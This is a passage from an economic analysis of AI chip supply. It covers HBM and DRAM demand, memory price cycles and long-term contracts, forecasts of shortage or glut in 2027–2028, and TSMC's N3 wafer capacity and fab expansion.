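Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are also moving to taller stacks, with 12 dies in the TPU v8AX and Trainium3 where their predecessors had 8. NVIDIA first planned Rubin Ultra with twice as many processor dies per package as Rubin, so memory per unit of computing grows by much less than the table suggests.

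The analysts' figures for DRAM imply that HBM demand in 2026 is about 34.6 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, enough to equip 15 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. For 2027, DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million accelerators. They would need 5.0 billion gigabytes if the average chip carries 192 gigabytes, 15% more than in 2026, and 7.5 billion if it carries 288, 73% more. Any forecast of HBM demand therefore depends heavily on the mix of products, which designers can still change a year or so ahead.

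AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM, which competes with HBM for the same wafers. Each of NVIDIA's new Vera CPUs comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as the previous generation, and serves two Rubin GPUs, which makes 768 gigabytes per GPU. Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which take as much wafer capacity as 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM at a trade ratio of three, or 1,152 at a ratio of four. Counting only HBM therefore leaves out about 40 to 50% of the DRAM wafer capacity that a Rubin system needs.

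Published estimates of future demand measure different things, so their growth rates are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What it measures | Figure | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, December 2025 | HBM revenue | $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028 | Combines volume and price |
| SK Hynix, October 2026 | Spending on AI data-centre infrastructure | About 40% growth a year to 2030 | Covers all equipment; HBM's share could change |
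| SK Hynix, October 2026 | DRAM bits that buyers can actually get | Mid-20s per cent growth in 2027 | Held down by supply |
| DIGITIMES, 2026 | High-end accelerators shipped | 26 million in 2027 | Doesn't give memory per chip |
| Dylan Patel, 2026 | DRAM wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin systems | About 170,000 | Needs a separate forecast of gigawatts |

Micron's forecast in *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) implies growth of about 40% a year. It is the only one in the table that measures HBM directly, but it stops in 2028 and predates most of 2026's price rises, so the same volume of memory could now bring in considerably more than $100 billion. SK Hynix's two figures come from its October earnings call, which 董 (2026) transcribed in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. They differ because the lower figure already allows for the shortage, which makes it closer to a supply forecast than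 a demand forecast.

Patel's figure of about 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt does not depend on price. If a gigawatt houses about 350,000 GPUs, as NVIDIA's numbers for Portsmouth imply, each GPU takes roughly half a wafer. Ten gigawatts of such systems would need 1.7 million wafers.

We can test whether 40% growth to 2030 is physically possible. Total DRAM demand in 2026 is about 396 billion gigabits, based on Chiam and colleagues' figures. If that includes HBM and the trade ratio is three, HBM takes about 22% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity, close to the 20% that upcurious gives for AI. The next table extends this to 2030, assuming a trade ratio of four and growth of 20% or 25% a year in total capacity, measured by how much ordinary DRAM it could make. These growth rates are roughly in line with SK Hynix's plans and its estimate for 2027.

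| HBM growth per year | DRAM capacity growth per year | HBM's share of capacity in 2030 | Change in all other DRAM, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 35% | +73% |
| 40% | 20% | 55% | +20% |
| 40% | 25% | 47% | +67% |
| 60% | 25% | 80% | −37% |

Growth of 40% a year is feasible, but HBM would take about half of all DRAM capacity by 2030. In the second row, all other uses of DRAM, including the memory attached to AI servers' CPUs, would have only 20% more bits after four years. Growth of 60%, the rate SK Hynix expects for cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, could not continue to 2030 unless memory makers expanded their factories much faster than they plan.

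HBM therefore limits the supply of AI computing power less over several years than over a few months. Given time, AI chip designers can pay memory makers to switch wafers from phone and PC memory to HBM, and most of the world's DRAM wafers still go to other products.

### How much a slump in phones and PCs would free

A fall in consumer device sales would free some DRAM wafers, but the trade ratio limits how much extra HBM they could yield. If sales fell by 25%, a case Chiam and colleagues considered, the freed bits would equal nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. Dividing by a trade ratio of three leaves about 27% more HBM. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger fall, and for a ratio of four.

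| Fall in consumer shipments | Ordinary DRAM freed (billion gigabits) | Extra HBM at a ratio of three | Extra HBM at a ratio of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 55.4 | 53% | 40% |

Even the smaller gains would take time and might not all reach HBM. The wafers must come from factories that can run suitable DRAM processes, and stacking and testing the chips requires spare equipment. Server makers would also bid for the freed memory, which they could use without any loss to the trade ratio. The analysts also believed that memory makers had already planned for a 10 to 15% fall in consumer shipments, so the first row of the table is probably not extra supply.

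Still, a deep slump in consumer demand would help accelerator makers more with memory than with logic. An extra 27% of HBM would equip about 4 million chips with 288 gigabytes each, while moving a quarter of smartphones' N3 wafers to accelerators would provide logic for only about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. The two calculations cover different groups of devices, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that accelerator makers would run short of logic before they had used all the released memory.

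### Using less memory, or slower memory, per chip

Designers can also get more accelerators out of a fixed supply of HBM by accepting slower memory. In September 2026 NVIDIA lowered the listed memory bandwidth of Rubin from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). A Rubin GPU has eight stacks with 2,048 connections each, so the change reduces the speed needed on each connection from about 10.7 to 9.4 gigabits per second. This makes some stacks usable that would have been too slow before.

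Whether NVIDIA made the change for this reason is less clear. Samsung and SK Hynix had already announced HBM4 at 11.7 gigabits per second, although an announced speed doesn't show how many stacks reach it. NVIDIA gave no explanation. It also cut the speed of NVLink, its connection between GPUs, from 3.6 to 3.0 terabytes per second, which a shortage of fast HBM cannot explain. Power limits or another design problem might explain both cuts.

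Relaxing the speed requirement also means that each GPU does up to 13% less work on tasks limited by memory bandwidth. To make up for a 13% loss, NVIDIA would have to ship about 15% more GPUs, so the change helps overall only if many stacks were failing on speed alone.

The evidence about stack heights is firmer. On the October call, SK Hynix confirmed that some customers were moving from 12-die to 8-die stacks because they wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. With eight stacks to an accelerator, 9.6 million DRAM dies equip 100,000 accelerators in 12-die stacks and 150,000 in 8-die stacks, though each accelerator has a third less memory if the dies are the same. Shorter stacks also have better yields. Building 150,000 accelerators instead of 100,000 takes 50% more base dies, processor dies and advanced packages, which moves part of the shortage to other suppliers.

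Newer dies can offset some of the memory lost when a stack has fewer dies. SK Hynix gave the example of a customer that goes from 12 dies of HBM4 to 8 dies of HBM4E. If each die grows from 24 to 32 gigabits, the stack shrinks only from 36 to 32 gigabytes. Nexithon Technologies describes a larger reduction for Rubin Ultra, in which 8-die HBM4 would replace 12-die HBM4E from the second quarter of 2027. With the same capacities for HBM4 and HBM4E dies as in SK Hynix's example, each stack would shrink from 48 to 24 gigabytes. NVIDIA has not confirmed this change.

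SK Hynix argues that none of this changes its medium-term outlook for HBM demand. That is reasonable as long as HBM limits output, because designers use the memory they save to build more accelerators and buy as much in total as before. The argument fails once something else limits output. If TSMC had no wafers for the additional 50,000 processors in the example, smaller stacks would reduce HBM purchases.

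Chinese memory makers could also add to world supply, mainly by making ordinary DRAM. If CXMT, the best known of them, supplied an extra 5% of the world's DRAM bits, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could in principle shift enough wafers to HBM to make 14 to 19% more of it, depending on the trade ratio. SK Hynix dismissed CXMT as a near-term threat on its October call, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nexithon Technologies. SK Hynix is a poor judge of this because it competes with CXMT, but the trade ratio does mean that CXMT would have to expand a great deal to have much effect on accelerators.

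### How far to trust the suppliers' forecasts

SK Hynix has made the boldest predictions of a long shortage. On 10 July 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said 2027 would be the "worst year" for the memory shortage, which he expected to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026). In October the company repeated the 2030 date and said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029.

SK Hynix had strong incentives to make these statements. Kwak spoke on the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq, after a sale that raised $26.5 billion. By the October call, the share price had fallen just over half from its mid-year peak as investors worried about a slowdown in AI spending, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The company was also negotiating multi-year contracts, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign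 them.

Capacity described as "sold out" is only partly under contract. Signed long-term agreements cover just over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the claim about 2029 includes volumes still under negotiation. The statement that customers want more than twice what the company can supply may also overstate demand. A buyer who needs 100 stacks and expects to receive half of any order has good reason to ask for 200, and may ask Samsung and Micron for some of the same stacks. Deposits discourage this only in signed contracts. Demand is very probably above supply, since customers would hardly accept smaller stacks otherwise, but it could be well below twice supply.

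The other suppliers agree about the near term but are more cautious about later years. Micron said in December 2025 that DRAM would stay in substantially short supply through 2026 and beyond. In July 2026 Samsung said that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that the shortage might last until 2028. It repeated the 2028 forecast in October, citing market research firms. All three companies sell memory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

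Construction times support the forecast for 2027, whatever the companies' motives. No large new factory can reach full output that year, apart from M15X, which SK Hynix expects to have filled already. A shortage in 2028 is likely but less certain, because several plants start up that year and a single change in stack height can shift demand by a third. For 2029 and 2030, the main uncertainty is how many finished shells the three companies will equip. SK Hynix warns investors in its prospectus about recurring periods of oversupply, and its plan to install tools only as demand appears suggests that it doesn't consider a shortage in 2030 certain.

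## Past memory booms and the risk of oversupply

SK Hynix has good reason to warn investors about oversupply. Memory makers have repeatedly gone from record profits to a slump within a year or two, and by November 2026 several analysts expected DRAM prices to start falling in 2028. If the analysts are right, memory could stop limiting accelerator output well before the suppliers say it will.

### How a shortage leads to a glut

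A memory boom begins when demand grows faster than makers expected. Phones and servers can't work without DRAM, so buyers bid the price up sharply. High prices make new factories look profitable, and several companies decide to build at about the same time. A new chip factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. Samsung estimates more than three years. Prices stay high while the factories go up, which encourages more building. By the time the new output arrives, demand may have slowed.

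Suppose three firms together make 100 units of memory a year, and buyers want 100 units at a price of 100. Demand jumps in year 1, and each firm orders a factory that will make another 20 units a year starting in year 4. Suppose also that buyers purchase 1% less when the price rises by roughly 3%. The price is then 100 × (demand ÷ supply)³, where demand is the amount buyers would want at a price of 100.

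| Year | Demand | Supply | Price | Industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 173 | 17,300 |
| 2 | 130 | 100 | 220 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 135 | 100 | 246 | 24,600 |
| 4 | 135 | 160 | 60 | 9,600 |

In year 4 the firms sell 60% more memory but take in 61% less money, even though demand hasn't fallen. If demand had kept growing by 20 units a year, it would have reached 180 and the price would have been 142. If only two of the firms had built, the price would have been 90 and the industry would have earned about 30% more while selling less memory, but no firm can count on a rival to hold back.

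Prices can stay low for a long time because a finished factory is cheap to run compared with what it cost to build. Its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers materials, power and wages. Customers' stockpiling makes the price swings larger. They order extra during a shortage as a precaution, and CIGI describes hoarding in the current shortage by everyone from street traders to major manufacturers. When prices start to fall, customers use up their stocks instead of buying.

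### The booms that ended in 2019 and 2023

SK Hynix's accounts show the last two cycles clearly because the company makes little besides memory. The figures are in trillions of won, and capital spending is the cash it paid for plant and equipment.

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 2017 | 30.1 | 13.7 | 9 |
| 2018 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 16 |
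| 2019 | 27.0 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 2020 | 31.9 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 2021 | 43.0 | 12.4 | 12 |
| 2022 | 44.6 | 6.8 | 19 |
| 2023 | 32.8 | −7.7 | 8 |

DRAM contract prices roughly tripled between mid-2016 and September 2018, as cloud companies built data centres and phone makers put more memory in each phone. Then the cloud companies paused buying to use up their stockpiles. A standard 8-gigabit chip for PCs fell from $8.19 in September 2018 to $2.81 in December 2019, a drop of 66%. SK Hynix's revenue fell by a third in 2019, but its operating profit fell by 87% because most of its costs were fixed. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip division all still made a profit that year.

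The pandemic boom was milder, but the bust that followed was much worse. People working from home bought PCs, and manufacturers stockpiled parts because they worried about chip shortages. The price of the same chip recovered to $4.10 in mid-2021, then fell 68% to $1.30 by September 2023. SK Hynix's capital spending peaked in 2022, when its profit was already falling, presumably because it had committed to much of that spending during the boom. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its fiscal year. Hutcheson (2025) reports in *The Chip Insider®* that memory inventories reached 31 weeks in the first quarter of 2023.

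The three companies' response to that glut helped cause the present shortage. They all processed fewer wafers, and SK Hynix spent about 11 trillion won less on plant and equipment in 2023 than in 2022, a cut equal to more than half of what it later budgeted for its M15X factory. When it announced M15X in 2022, SK Hynix planned to finish the building by early 2025, but it suspended the project during the slump and opened the cleanroom only in October 2025. Without the slump, companies would have started other factories in 2023 that would be opening in 2026. Hutcheson calls the shortage, in some ways, a "classic reversal" of the 2023 glut. HBM also contributed to the shortage by later taking more than a fifth of the world's DRAM wafer capacity.

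### The case that this boom is different

The analyst Stacy Rasgon counts three to six makers of each type of memory today, compared with about 30 two or three decades ago, according to *Battle for the AI Data Center* from the investment newsletter Fireside Alpha. Rasgon concludes that downturns now bring losses rather than bankruptcies. Three firms should also find it easier than 30 to avoid building too much at once, though today's three main DRAM makers also dominated the market during the slumps of 2018 and 2022.

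Memory makers might have learned from the 2023 glut. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028* quotes Samsung telling investors that it would aim for long-term profitability rather than expand rapidly, to "minimize the risk of oversupply".

TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* argues that memory is still cyclical but becoming less so, because most HBM is not a commodity. Suppliers qualify HBM for particular accelerators and agree volumes in advance, so they have less reason than with ordinary DRAM to build up stock for unknown buyers. Samsung, for example, had sold all its 2027 HBM by autumn 2026, according to Zhang's *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (2026).

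The strongest new evidence comes from long-term agreements, multi-year contracts that commit a supplier and a customer to volumes. SK Hynix's terms come from Evertiq, Samsung's coverage from TweakTown, and Micron's terms from its June 2026 earnings call (Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*) and from Zhang.

| Company | Business under multi-year agreements | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | More than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | 14 large customers; typically five years; prices follow the market within an agreed range |
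| Samsung | 60–70% of capacity, as agreements are completed | Multi-year volumes for data-centre operators and AI companies |
| Micron | About half of revenue or more, once all are signed | 26 agreements by November 2026; the largest generally have a price ceiling and floor |

Micron's contracts are "take-or-pay", so a customer owes the money even if it doesn't want the memory. The first 16 run from 2026 to 2030, and customers backed them with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay), according to Fortune (2026). By November the total for 26 agreements had reached $32 billion. The deposits are unrestricted, according to S&P Global (2026), so Micron can spend them on construction. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the cost of a memory factory at $15 to $20 billion, so the $18 billion in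 June deposits would pay for about one. Customers are therefore helping to fund the expansion, which gives them a reason to want its output.

The contracts protect Micron's revenue much less than its volumes. S&P Global reports that the first 16 contracts guarantee at least $100 billion, or about $20 billion a year. TrendForce expected worldwide DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027. A company with a fifth of that market would get $230 billion. Later agreements will have raised the guaranteed amount, but Micron could still lose most of its revenue in a slump without any customer breaking a contract.

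### The case that it will end in the same way

Sceptics doubt that customers will honour the contracts in a slump. Memory buyers also signed long-term agreements in earlier booms, but those usually fixed volumes and left prices to regular negotiation. When prices fell, suppliers let customers reduce or postpone their commitments because they did not want to sue their largest buyers.

Deposits discourage customers from abandoning a contract, unless the market price falls too far. Suppose a customer has agreed to pay at least $5 a unit and has put down $1.10 a unit, the same ratio of deposits and guarantees to minimum revenue as in Micron's first 16 agreements. If the market price falls to $4.50, honouring the contract costs the customer 50 cents a unit more than buying elsewhere, but abandoning it means losing the $1.10 deposit. Below $3.90, the customer would save money by leaving, unless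 the supplier could enforce the rest of the contract in court.

Goldman Sachs has tested the real agreements in a similar way. According to Zhang, the bank estimates that ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall 32 to 54% below its base case over the next two years before customers had a real incentive to default. That base case already includes a 19% fall in 2028. If the range applies to that year, the threshold is 45 to 63% below the 2027 price. Prices fell 66% and 68% from peak to trough in the slumps that ended in 2019 and 2023, so a repeat of either could make default worthwhile for many customers. Goldman thinks the damage to suppliers would be limited even then.

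Contracts can also make the rest of the market more volatile. If 65% of output is under contract and those customers take exactly what they agreed, a 5% shortage or surplus overall becomes one of about 14% for everyone else. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), a report from October, may reflect this effect. It cites industry sources who expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. Total output can hardly have been falling that fast while SK Hynix was filling a new factory. The sources were more likely describing the supply left for buyers without contracts, such as the firms that assemble memory modules for PCs.

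Making HBM to order protects against oversupply less than it seems to, because makers can use the wafers for ordinary DRAM instead. They have a reason to switch whenever ordinary DRAM pays better, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted it would in 2026. If HBM was using 22% of DRAM wafers and demand for it fell by a quarter, moving the unneeded wafers would increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 7%, enough to turn a small shortage into a surplus.

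Samsung's promise of restraint also looks weaker now. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will rise by 50% over 2026–2028, on a timeline more than six months earlier than the firm had expected. SK Hynix has moved the completion of all four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033. Outside the three big suppliers, Goldman expects the Chinese maker CXMT to increase its DRAM bit output by 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028, or about 80% over the two years, and to have 6% of the HBM market in 2028. CXMT therefore matters more to the risk of a glut than to near-term HBM supply.

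Finally, demand depends on a few cloud companies. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), memory will take 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by 50%. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $53 would go to everything except memory, including processors, networks and buildings. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on those other things. It is hard to see how they could use memory worth more than twice as much while spending less on the machines around it. Either memory prices will rise less than TrendForce assumed in August or the buyers will cut back on volume.

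The big technology companies also have limited room to spend more. According to Hwang (2026), in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*, Kang Kyung-soo of Counterpoint said in October that these companies' capital spending had exceeded 80% of their operating cash flow, compared with less than 50% in the past. Kang thought the growth of that spending could slow to nearly zero in 2028, just as the new factories open.

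### What each side expects in 2027 and 2028

Almost everyone expects memory to stay short for most of 2027, but they disagree about 2028. Goldman's shortage estimates come from Kim (2026), *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*, and its price forecasts come from Zhang. Yicai's *需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) gives TrendForce's base case, and the Japanese technology site すまほん gives TrendForce's pessimistic case. The other outside forecasts come from Masters (2026), *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, written for the research firm Gartner; Chiang (2026), *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*; and TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*.

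| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, October 2026 | Shortage | Shortage, lasting through 2030 |
| Micron, November 2026 | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | DRAM tight | New capacity starts to matter, but DRAM stays tight through 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | DRAM 5.1% short; prices up 32% | 1.2% short; prices down 19% |
| TrendForce base case, November 2026 | Price rises fade, perhaps to nothing in the second half | Prices fall from the first quarter |
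| TrendForce pessimistic case, November 2026 | Prices fall from the fourth quarter | Steeper falls |
| Counterpoint, October 2026 | Prices roughly stable | Prices may fall 20–30% |
| GF Securities, December 2026 | Modules peak at $16 per gigabyte | Modules fall to $8 in the base case |
| Sigmaintell, September 2026 | Gap narrows significantly | Market still growing; possible pullback in 2029 |

Few of these forecasters predict a true glut. Under Goldman's forecast, the average DRAM price in 2028 would be about 7% higher than in 2026, with demand still slightly above supply. Kang calls the expected fall a normalisation, as memory now going to servers returns to phones and cars. Kyung Kye-hyun, the former head of Samsung's chip business, is more pessimistic. He expected the shortage to begin easing in late 2027 as Chinese output grew, and warned that AI spending might slow after 2028 (Outlook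 Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (2026)). Investors had similar worries in July (Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026)). Goldman calculated that the Korean companies' share prices in November already reflected no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below its earlier baseline.

The outside forecasters don't sell memory, but their forecasts aren't fully independent of one another because they rely on many of the same factory plans and supply-chain reports. The forecasts can also change quickly. In July TrendForce still expected prices to keep rising through 2027.

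Thomas Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (September 2026), an analysis for CSIS, counts future overcapacity among the risks of the AI memory boom, along with shortages across other industries and questions about the resilience of US supply chains. These risks call for conflicting US policies. A factory subsidized during a shortage opens about three years later, possibly during a slump, but waiting for clearer evidence does nothing to relieve the shortage.

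Cheaper ordinary DRAM in 2028 would probably help the supply of accelerators at first, because memory makers would have more reason to move wafers to HBM. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $200 billion in 2027 to $237 billion in 2028 even as other memory gets cheaper. But a deep slump could lead the three companies to stop building factories, as they did in 2023. Construction takes about three years, so factories cancelled in 2028 would leave less capacity in 2031.

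Contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2027 will provide the first clear test. Continued rises would support the suppliers' view, flat prices would fit TrendForce's base case, and falling prices would fit its pessimistic one. Before then, a glut will become much more likely if cuts in DRAM orders start to exceed the extra orders from other buyers. In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server DRAM outside long-term agreements, and North American companies immediately bought what they had released. In flash storage, Chinese cuts exceeded the extra North American orders, and TrendForce now expects oversupply in 2027.

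Rising inventories would also point to a glut, as would customers asking to postpone contracted volumes or refusing to pay deposits on new agreements. If SK Hynix delayed equipping its finished shells, that would be harder to interpret, because it would suggest weak demand but also make oversupply less likely. Stack heights are the better sign for HBM. Designers who choose 8-die stacks to stretch a limited supply have little reason to continue once memory is plentiful, so a widespread return to 12 or 16 dies would suggest that something other than memory had become the limit on accelerator output.

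## Leading-edge wafers: whether chip fabrication becomes the limit

More memory would raise accelerator output only if there were enough processor dies to go with it. Cloud companies were already worried about the supply of dies in January 2026, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that they had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He said they had asked him to ignore other possible limits, such as electricity, which they had already spent five or six years planning for.

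### How AI outgrew its small share

Until 2025, logic chip fabrication did little to limit the supply of AI computing power because AI used only about an eighth of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. Most AI accelerators used 5-nanometre processes, while Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel filled most of TSMC's 3-nanometre (N3) lines with chips for phones and PCs.

In 2026 the main accelerator designers converged on TSMC's N3 process. NVIDIA moved to it with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3. Google's TPUs use it from version 7 onwards, and AMD, which adopted it earlier, still uses it for part of the MI400. Supporting chips moved to N3 too, including NVIDIA's Vera CPU and the newest network switches. TSMC also makes base dies for HBM on N3, so some memory stacks now depend on the same wafer supply as the processors.

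Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027, counting accelerators, their CPUs and networking chips. They modeled each product's volume because TSMC doesn't publish its customers' orders. TSMC's quarterly results are consistent with this trend. The next table multiplies its revenue by the share it reports for each market. "High-performance computing" includes AI accelerators but also PC and server processors.

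| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | High-performance computing | Smartphones | N3 share of wafer revenue | N2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 18.5 | 10.8 | 28% | – |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 21.9 | 9.3 | 25% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 26.5 | 8.8 | 30% | 3% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 9.8 | 33% | 8% |

Over these nine months, revenue from high-performance computing grew by about 70% and revenue from smartphones fell by 9%. Chiam and his co-authors say AI customers were getting clear priority. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei denied that the company favoured some customers over others. The revenue figures can't show who is right, because expensive memory was also weakening demand for phones.

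### Why phone makers can give up less each year

If AI has a share *s* of the wafers and takes a fraction *f* of everyone else's, its supply grows by *f*(1 − *s*)/*s*, which shrinks quickly as *s* rises.

| AI's share of wafers | Gain from taking a quarter of the rest | Gain from taking all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2025) | 183% | 733% |
| 60% (N3, 2026) | 17% | 67% |
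| 86% (N3, 2027) | 4% | 16% |

Buying a quarter of other users' wafers could in principle have almost tripled AI companies' supply of logic chips in 2025, but would add 4% in 2027.

The March analysis forecast that smartphones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A quarter of them is about 109,000 wafers, which the analysts convert into 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. This is surprisingly low, because a wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest printable size and a Rubin GPU has two, so one wafer should supply perhaps 20 GPUs after ordinary losses. The analysts may be including the CPUs, switches and other N3 chips that go with each GPU. If NVIDIA already had enough of those chips, as well as the memory and packaging, the same wafers could yield closer to 2 million GPUs.

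If AI's share of TSMC's N3 output rose from 60% to 86% in 2027, AI would get 43% more wafers even if TSMC added no capacity. If N3 output also grew by 25% a year, AI's supply of N3 wafers would grow by 79% in 2027 and by at most 45% in 2028, when AI would be using all N3 output. From 2029, its supply could grow only as fast as N3 output, by 25% a year.

It is also uncertain how many N3 wafers phone makers will release. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that smartphone shipments would fall by more than 10% in 2026, but TSMC mainly supplies chips for expensive phones, and Wei said in April that these were still selling well. Phone makers are also moving to N2 as part of their normal product plans, which frees N3 wafers without anyone outbidding them. The 2027 estimate already assumes that some of these wafers will be freed.

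### TSMC's expansion

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches a target. In April 2026 it announced that it would make an exception for N3 and open three more fabs (chip factories), in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It added a fourth to the plan in October, according to 张's transcript of the call.

| Project | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| N3, Tainan, first additional fab | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
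| N3, Arizona, second fab | Built, with tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3, Tainan, second additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| N3, Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |
| N2, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | In production since late 2025 | N2 capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| A14, the generation after N2 | Trial production due in 2027 | 2028 |

The dates in the last column mark the start of production, and Wei says a fab takes another one to two years to ramp up. The first new Tainan fab might therefore reach full output between early 2028 and mid-2029, and the second about a year later. Wei also says a new fab takes two to three years to build. TSMC announced the first Tainan fab only about a year before its planned opening, so construction had presumably already begun.

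Until these fabs open, TSMC has to get more from its existing ones. It is converting N5 tools in Tainan to make N3 wafers. The conversion takes capacity from NVIDIA's Blackwell, which uses a 5-nanometre-class process, so it adds fewer accelerators than the N3 figures alone suggest. TSMC also does some N3 processing steps at other fabs with spare tools. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 production above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Wei has mentioned productivity gains of 1 or 2% from using AI in the fabs, which cost TSMC almost nothing.

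TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In July, the company raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion, from the $52–56 billion planned in January, and assigned 70 to 80% of it to advanced processes. Some of the increase won't add capacity. Wei told an analyst that tool price inflation was the second reason for the increase, after customer demand. N2 also costs substantially more than N3 for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity.

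By the end of September 2026 TSMC had spent $40.6 billion of a budget of at least $60 billion. To meet that budget it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last three months of the year, 24% more than in its biggest quarter of 2026 so far. Large payments may fall due then. But TSMC said in October that the supply of tools was tight, so a total well below $60 billion would suggest that equipment was arriving late.

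Analysts expect TSMC to spend still more in 2027. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, and the average in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion. Even at $75 billion, TSMC would spend more in 2026 and 2027 combined than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years.

TSMC has set no dates for much of its longer-term plan. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the extra money would pay for perhaps four or more wafer and packaging fabs, on a schedule that depended on the market. In October he said TSMC had also sent teams to look at sites in Texas. If a new site takes three to five years from the start of construction to full output, none of this can add much before 2030.

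### Whether TSMC invested too late

In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". He was discussing TSMC's early work with tool suppliers, so he was saying that the company could build what it planned, not that the plan would meet demand. Later on the same call, an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big".

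Huang's claim was a little too confident, even as a statement about construction. Wei said on the same call that TSMC sometimes had to direct money to "bottleneck tools" and that testing machines were in short supply. In January he had worried about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for the expansion. None of these problems has visibly delayed a fab, and TSMC has brought the Arizona date forward. Morningstar thought the July budget eased concerns about supply bottlenecks, and it raised its forecasts of TSMC's capital spending for 2026 to 2030 by an average of 22%.

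Chiam and colleagues say demand caught TSMC "flat-footed", because the AI build-out began in late 2022 but the company's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. They argue that a shortage of cleanroom space will prevent TSMC from fully meeting demand until about early 2028. Construction times support their argument. A fab that reaches full output in 2027 usually requires a decision to build between 2022 and 2024, and TSMC's capital spending was still below $30 billion in 2024.

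TSMC had reasons to be cautious. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". If demand fell short, TSMC would lose money on idle fabs, as the memory makers did in 2023.

TSMC also can't gauge demand by adding up its customers' forecasts. If four accelerator designers each honestly expect to win 35% of a market, together they will ask for enough wafers to supply 140% of it. Wei made the same point in July, saying "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore also talks to the cloud companies that buy the accelerators and asks about their finances. It tracks the construction and power supply of their data centres too, because it doesn't want its chips to end up in storage.

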